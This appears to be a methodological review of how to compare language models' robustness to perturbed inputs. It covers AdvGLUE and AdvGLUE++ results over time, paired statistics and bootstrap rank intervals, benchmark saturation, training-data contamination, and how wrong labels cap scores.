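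Severity can affect the ranking when models degrade at different rates. Romanou and colleagues added increasing numbers of typos and padding characters to prompts for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Typos lowered both models' performance fairly steadily, while quotation marks caused sharper drops at high counts and spaces had little effect. If two models' performance curves cross, a mild suite and a harsh one will rank them in opposite orders, and each ranking will be correct for its severity. A test at a single severity can't detect a crossing, so it is worth testing at least two.

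When two suites rank models differently because they use different scores, applying the same score to both sets of saved answers removes the disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B's first place on FinQA is an example.

Label errors are harder to spot because they make strong models look fragile. Suppose an edit doesn't change any model's answers but leaves 10% of the items in a two-way task with the wrong label. A model with 95% accuracy on the originals will score 86% on the edited items, a drop of 9 points, while a model with 75% accuracy will score 70%, a drop of 5. If drops grow with accuracy, and the best models give the same "wrong" answer to the same items, the tester should read those items. The restyled reviews are likely to contain such errors. One original calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", but a rewrite in the style of Romantic poetry ends at "the film's young ladies'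 view" and loses the praise.

### A comparison that would hold up

A comparison should use identical items for every model. With a toolkit, this means generating the perturbed texts once, saving them, and reusing the file with the same instruction and scoring rule. Running an attack separately against each model produces a different test for each. If the comparison needs attack items, the surrogate model used to generate them should be unrelated to all the candidates.

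The next step is to compare models item by item. Suppose models X and Y each classify 400 perturbed reviews. Both are right on 300 and both are wrong on 38, X alone is right on 40, and Y alone is right on 22. X scores 85% and Y 80.5%. If these are treated as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 9.7 points, which includes zero. But items that both models got right or both got wrong contribute nothing to the difference, and an interval that accounts for the pairing runs from 0.7 to 8.3 points, which favours X. To compare accuracy drops, the tester subtracts each model's result on the perturbed item from its result on the original, then compares those differences between models. This is noisier because it involves four answers per item instead of two.

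Ranks also need intervals, and the bootstrap is the easiest way to get them. It draws 400 items at random from the 400, allowing repeats, ranks the models on that draw, and does this several thousand times. If a model ranks between second and fifth in 95% of the draws, its published rank should be "2 to 5". When each item has several perturbed copies, the copies must stay together in the draw, because a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. For a correlation between suites, the bootstrap should resample models instead of items, and in whole families, as Desai and colleagues do, so that four Llama models don't count as four independent observations.

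Small gaps between scores are easy to overinterpret without confidence intervals. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) ranks four classifiers by robustness and by a combined score for robustness and fairness, and DistilBERT comes first in one ranking and last in the other. But the four robustness scores lie between 0.700 and 0.717, so a different sample of texts might well have changed their order.

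Some recent benchmark papers check how stable their rankings are. *Benchmark^2* (2026) ranks models on 100 random draws of items, averages Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, over all pairs of draws, and treats values above 0.7 as high. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares five content moderators on seven benchmarks. When it cut each benchmark from 200 items to 50, the order stayed the same in 92% of draws. Perfect agreement across draws of 150 items is weaker evidence than it looks, because draws that large from the same 200 items overlap heavily. *Safety-Flag* also dropped each benchmark in turn to see whether any single one decided the result. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) relays a warning that textbook formulas for uncertainty can mislead on benchmarks of a few hundred items.

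Results for each type of perturbation should come before any average, because an average can hide large differences. In Wang and colleagues' AdvGLUE results, RoBERTa averages 50.21 and a version trained with a method called FreeLB averages 50.47, but the FreeLB version scores much higher on CheckList (66.87 against 37.78) and lower on typos (53.23 against 57.19) and distractions (37.72 against 41.89). The FreeLB version would be the better choice for handling negation, but the worse one for text with many typos. If a single number is needed, the tester should fix the weights before seeing any scores, preferably based on how often each kind of edit appears in real messages.

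Comparing many models also produces false alarms, as testing many subpopulations does, because ten models make 45 pairs. A tester choosing one model can avoid most of them by naming the two or three serious candidates in advance and using the budget to test those on more items.

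## Checking that a suite still separates current models

A tester can rank two models only if their scores differ by more than chance would produce. That gets harder as models improve, because their scores crowd together near the top. This has happened with some edits in the older suites but not others, so it is worth running a suite on a few current models before relying on it and, if all the scores are high, finding out why.

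### How many items a small gap needs

Suppose two models take a test of 500 perturbed film reviews, and one gets 97% right and the other 96%. An accuracy *p* on *n* items has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances of the two models add up, so the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √((0.97 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 500) ≈ 0.023

The gap is 1 point, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the model with the lower score could easily be the better one. Solving the formula for *n* shows that a 1-point margin requires about 2,600 items. A test of that size detects a true 1-point gap only about half the time. Detecting it in 80% of runs takes about 5,300 items.

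The formula assumes that the models were tested on different items. Comparing them item by item, as the previous section advised, reduces the number of items needed. If the weaker model alone gets 10 of the 500 reviews wrong and the stronger model alone gets 5 wrong, the margin of error is 1.5 points, and about 1,150 reviews would reduce it to 1 point.

Scores get less noisy near the top of the scale. On the same 500 items, two models at 75% and 74% would have a margin of 5.4 points, more than twice the margin at 97% and 96%. Saturation is still a problem because the gaps between models shrink even faster than the margin does. At 97% and 96%, the models have 15 and 20 wrong answers, so a few bad labels could decide the comparison.

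### AdvGLUE scores since 2021

AdvGLUE is probably the easiest of the six suites to follow over time, because researchers kept testing new models on it. These are average accuracies across its tasks:

| Published | Model | Items | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Test set | 60.9% |
| February 2023 | ChatGPT | Development set | 70.1% |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | Test set | 78.2% |
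| April 2025 | DeepSeek Chat | Development set | 76.8% |

The ChatGPT figure comes from *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that made AdvGLUE. ChatGPT had no API yet, so they used only the 576 public development items. They report attack success rates, but the figures match plain error rates on the perturbed items, from 18.0% on duplicate questions to 39.9% on film reviews. ChatGPT made the fewest errors on all five tasks, but on film reviews it beat Google's Flan-T5 by only one item out of 148, and several of the nine other models performed close to chance.

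*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's models, includes results on AdvGLUE's private test set. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 scored 87.6% on the original items and 78.2% on the perturbed ones. The best model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard at the time scored higher on the original items (92.7%) but much lower on the perturbed ones (65.8%). GPT-3.5 scored about the same as that model on the perturbed items (67.4%). Adding a warning about typos and other tampering to the prompt made no significant difference to either OpenAI model's results.

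In April 2025, DeepSeek Chat scored highest of the 16 models that Deniz and colleagues tested, with 434 of the 576 development items right, against 393 for ChatGPT two years earlier. That gain of 7 points is larger than the margin of about 5, but the two groups used different prompts. Two small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning output came last in the same comparison and got 0% on RTE, where guessing would get about half right. Deniz and colleagues suspect that the reasoning data made these models less robust, but a score of exactly zero suggests that the scorer couldn't find an answer in their replies.

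The newest models with published AdvGLUE scores seem to be those in that comparison, including xAI's Grok 3. More recent results exist for ANLI, the inference set that also supplies some of AdvGLUE's items. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* that Grok 4.7 scored 77.9% on part of ANLI and Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2%, compared with 56.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

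The best scores on AdvGLUE rose quickly until 2023 and then stayed in the high 70s, so the suite is not saturated in the usual sense. The plateau could mean that the remaining items are hard or that some of their labels are wrong.

### AdvGLUE++ and its surrogates

AdvGLUE's attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa. For AdvGLUE++, *DecodingTrust* repeated five of the word-level attacks against three open chat models from 2023: Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The original attacks try to lower the scores BERT's final layer gives each label. A chat model has no such layer, so the AdvGLUE++ attacks target the probability the model assigns to each label as its answer.

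| Items built to fool | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 78.2% | 67.4% |
| Alpaca | 55.6% | 49.2% |
| Vicuna | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| StableVicuna | 63.3% | 59.7% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks, so they don't show that attacks on newer models generally find weaknesses that attacks on BERT miss. On film reviews, GPT-4 scored higher on all three new sets (77% to 85%) than on AdvGLUE (70%). On duplicate questions, its score fell from 92% on AdvGLUE to 23% on the items built against Alpaca.

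A score of 23% on a two-way task is far below chance, and GPT-3.5 scored 25%. The two models must therefore have given the same "wrong" answer on about half of the items or more. They may share a weakness with Alpaca, which was trained on text from GPT-3.5. The attacks may also have changed the correct answers. Swapping a word in one of two equivalent questions can easily give them different meanings, and *DecodingTrust* describes the attacks without mentioning any human check of the labels. AdvGLUE's workers rejected 63% of the attack items they saw, so a good part of the drop on AdvGLUE++ could come from bad items.

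Researchers still use the set. DeepSeek Chat averaged 57.6% on it in April 2025, within the range GPT-4 had scored two years earlier. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses three of the set's tasks to measure how much accuracy compressed models lose under attack. Comparing a model with its compressed version is a safer use, since most of the bad labels affect both versions alike.

### The argument that robustness follows accuracy

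*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan et al., February 2026) argues that a model becomes robust once it masters a task. If so, saturation is a good sign.

Their 600 questions came from six datasets: IMDB film reviews, BoolQ, the exam questions of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, RewardBench (which tests how well models judge other models' replies) and GPQA. The nine open-weight models included two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, three Llama models and Mistral Large 3. The 24 versions of each question combined

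- two wordings of the prompt
- two or four solved examples
- no noise, tabs or other characters in place of spaces, or a random 70-character string at each end
- a sampling temperature of 0.2 or 0.6.

The models gave 129,600 answers in total. On IMDB, their accuracy ranged from 95% to 97%, and each model gave the same answer to all 24 versions of a review for between 81% and 94% of reviews. Across all datasets, each extra point of accuracy came with about one extra point of consistency (a slope of 1.05).

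To show that accuracy alone doesn't explain this consistency, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent a model would be if its errors fell at random. A model with 97% accuracy would be right in all 24 versions only 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of the time. The models they tested beat this baseline by 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ. But the baseline is easy to beat because errors tend to cluster on a few confusing reviews. Running the unaltered prompt 24 times would have given a harder baseline.

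The data support a narrower claim than the title. "Emergent" suggests that a model becomes robust as it gets better at a task, but the study compares finished models and doesn't track any of them as they improve. The trend also comes mostly from the gap between easy and hard datasets (see the previous section). Within IMDB, accuracy varied by 2 points and consistency by 13, so accuracy can't explain much of the difference in consistency between models. On MMLU, the two gpt-oss models differed by 6 points in accuracy and by 40% in consistency.

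Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also conclude that different perturbations act like interchangeable noise, because no setting moved average accuracy much. However, an average can stay the same when some answers improve and others get worse. They also tested only mild changes, with no typos, synonym swaps or misleading sentences. The study does establish that open-weight models answer easy questions fairly consistently under light changes to the prompt. Even so, the models gave more than one answer for 6% to 19% of the film reviews, the easiest of the six datasets.

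### Edits that still cause large drops

High accuracy on the original items did not protect models in several other recent studies. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, wanted to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. They inserted invisible Unicode characters after every visible one, so that a person sees the question unchanged but a model receives a stream of single letters and junk. The test was GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems:

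| Invisible characters after each letter | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

These models perform almost identically on the clean problems and very differently on the altered ones. The labels are also certain to be correct, because the visible text is unchanged. Few ordinary users will send such text, and a line of code can remove the invisible characters before the text reaches the model. The result matters more for content filters, because someone could use invisible characters to get past one.

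In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) changed only the order of the input texts. They gave 15 models 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels was more common, for example whether most of the reviews were positive or negative. The split was always 1,100 to 900, and the order of the texts can't affect the correct answer. Every text was easy enough that two of the models had classified it correctly on its own.

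Every model's accuracy differed between the best and worst of seven orderings, by at least 40 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and by about 90 for some models. Models usually did best when the majority texts came first. Comparing only the best and worst orderings exaggerates the gap, but with 30 runs per ordering, a model that guessed would show a gap of about 25 points, well below the smallest observed. Two models ran out of room to answer in about nine runs out of ten, so their figures mean little.

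Chen and colleagues read the reasoning behind 222 wrong answers. In 72% of cases, the reasoning mostly covered consecutive texts from the beginning of the list and usually stopped within the first 200, so the models may not have worked through all the texts. Skipping texts is a serious fault in a tool for summarizing customer reviews, but it has little to do with how well a model handles unusual wording.

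Other results depend on how much the edit changes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses puzzles about who stands in front of whom. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Completely rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5, although the correct answers stayed the same. In *Lost in Reordering* (2026), reordering the parts of GSM8K questions in Hindi and Malayalam lowered accuracy by as little as 3 points in some cases, and in one case from 66.5% to 33.4%. The reordering was partly random, so some of those questions may have become awkward for human readers too.

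*FLUKE* covers a wider range of edits, with about 100 human-checked items for each. Fluent changes to syntax or style hurt performance more than flipped letters did, and negation hurt it most. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason before answering, were less robust on some tasks than models that don't. Larger models were more robust only to surface-level edits. A suite made up mostly of typos would miss these results and make robustness appear to improve steadily with size.

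### Four explanations for a high score

When every candidate scores 95% or more on a perturbed test, several possible explanations need separate checks: the base task may be too easy, the models may have seen the items in training, the items may target weaknesses that only older models had, or the models may have become more robust.

**Easy base tasks.** The weakest candidate's score on the unaltered items is the quickest check. Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, got 96% on IMDB in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study, so light edits to those reviews had little chance of separating anyone. A more revealing check is to delete information that a person would need. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every noun from inference pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

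*R* = 100 × (perturbed accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A high *R* is undesirable here because it means models can guess the answer without the nouns. For models that answered directly, *R* was 36% to 72% on MNLI, the source of AdvGLUE's main inference items, and 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to avoid such clues. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 54.3% on MNLI, where chance is 33%.

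**Items seen in training.** Testers can search for test items in training data that developers publish. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched data used to train the fully open OLMo models for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 21% of MNLI's premises and 72% of those in ANLI's first round, but few of the longer hypotheses, so the training data mostly contained the source texts and not the test items. The models lost about as much accuracy under perturbation on items whose premises were found as on the others. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

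Most developers don't publish their data, so new items are a better check. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after September 1, 2026 and had two language models that weren't under test write second sentences for them. Some of these followed MNLI's style and others avoided its verbal cues. A smaller group of pairs came from the first and current versions of new articles. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and 368 pairs passed. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). Since no model could have seen either set, the cues explain the difference better than memory does. Most pairs were labelled by only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

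Testing a model on the same film review with new typos will show whether it has memorised the published perturbed copy, but checking whether it has memorised the original review and its label requires new reviews.

**Items aimed at older models.** A tester can compare items found by a search against BERT with items made without a search. In *DecodingTrust*'s results, GPT-4 failed 20% of AdvGLUE's word-level attack items, but 37% of StressTest's distractions and 33% of CheckList's, which add the same sort of irrelevant text whatever the model. This suggests that some of the attack items are less effective against newer models. Rerunning an attack against a newer surrogate is a more direct check, provided that people relabel the output. Without relabelling, the drop on AdvGLUE++ can't show whether this is true.

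The best evidence of a real gain in robustness would be a newer model losing less than an older one on freshly written items that both answer correctly before the edit. GPT-4 lost 9 points on AdvGLUE, compared with 27 for the previous best model, which fits a real gain but doesn't rule out other explanations. Zhuo and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by splitting GSM8K problems into single characters without adding noise, so only the way the model receives the text changed. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 58.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only from 95.6% to 93.0% for the 32-billion-parameter one. This looks like a real gain with size, although a larger model may also remember more of a dataset that has been public since 2021.

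### The ceiling that wrong labels set

If a share *w* of the labels is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − *w*. With 10% wrong labels it scores 90%, and no improvement in the models can raise that. On a two-way task, a model with true accuracy *a* will score

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

because it gets credit for its own mistakes on the mislabelled items. With 10% wrong labels, a model that is really 98% accurate scores 88.4%, so a true gap of 2 points between it and a perfect model shrinks to 1.6.

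The wrong labels also add noise. If each model were tested on a separate sample of items, shrinking the margin of error to the size of the gap between them would take about 190 items with perfect labels and about 2,900 with 10% of labels wrong. Comparing them item by item on the same sample reduces the 2,900 to about 300, because most of the mislabelled items count against both models and cancel out.

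A score above the ceiling set by label errors is a warning sign. If careful readers find that 5% of the labels are wrong and a model scores 98%, it must be matching some of the wrong labels. It may have memorised the answers or learned the annotators' habits.

AdvGLUE's plateau in the high 70s may be partly such a ceiling. A majority of its qualified workers disagreed with the recorded label on 15 of 100 unaltered inference pairs, and GPT-4 scored 83% on that task's unaltered pairs. The human filter should have removed many of the doubtful pairs, but the distraction and human-crafted items didn't go through it. A tester could check by relabelling the development items that all the best models get wrong.

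Testers still make this mistake with newer models. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used nlpaug to perturb students' short science answers and had Qwen 2.5-72B mark them. Synonym swaps reduced its agreement with the human marks more than any other edit. In the two failures that Deng and colleagues examined, the swap had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so marking such answers wrong may be correct.

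### What it costs to restore the differences

Harder base tasks leave more room for models to differ. *TrustDABench*, which perturbs data-analysis problems, still separates eight recent models. Claude-Sonnet-5 is the most robust overall and Qwen3-30B-A3B the least, though several models in the middle rank differently on its two datasets. Harder tasks also require expert time, because a crowd worker can relabel a film review but not a statistical analysis. Answers to questions at the edge of a model's ability vary more from run to run, so a tester has to run the unaltered items more times.

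Regenerating attacks is more expensive than it seems because few items survive filtering. Wang and colleagues report an average survival rate of about 6.5% for AdvGLUE's film reviews. At that rate, building 2,600 items would take about 40,000 attempts, but applying AdvGLUE's eight filtered attacks to SST-2's 872 development sentences gives only about 7,000. The tester would need many more labelled reviews to start from. At AdvGLUE's pay rates, labelling would cost roughly $2,300 for film reviews and $8,800 for inference pairs, and the items would start to become outdated as soon as the surrogate models did.

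Stronger perturbations are the easiest remedy, but their type matters. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that models with very different designs lose accuracy along nearly the same curve when words are deleted, but separate when the noise affects single characters. The paper attributes this to tokenization, since deleting a word removes only a token or two, while changing one letter can make the tokenizer split the whole word differently. Romanou and colleagues' results fit this, since word-level edits hurt all their models by similar amounts, while padding hurt some far more than others. Character noise is therefore a good way to separate models, though part of the difference comes from how each model splits up text. People should also attempt a sample at each noise level, because a test that human readers can't do no longer measures robustness.

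Testers can also keep an old suite and report failures only on items the model solves without the perturbation. These failures may not show up in average accuracy at all. When *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* added distracting statements to its puzzles, GPT-5-mini got 14.8% of them newly wrong and 14.6% newly right, so its accuracy barely changed, even though a user relying on one of the newly wrong answers would have noticed.

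To compare models fairly, the tester runs the unaltered items five times on every candidate and keeps those that all the models get right every time. Suppose 460 of 500 reviews qualify, and after typos are added, model X fails on 4 of them and model Y on 19. That difference is much clearer than 97% against 96%, and the tester can read all 23 failures to check for bad labels. This takes five extra runs per model, plus one more run of the unaltered items as a noise baseline.
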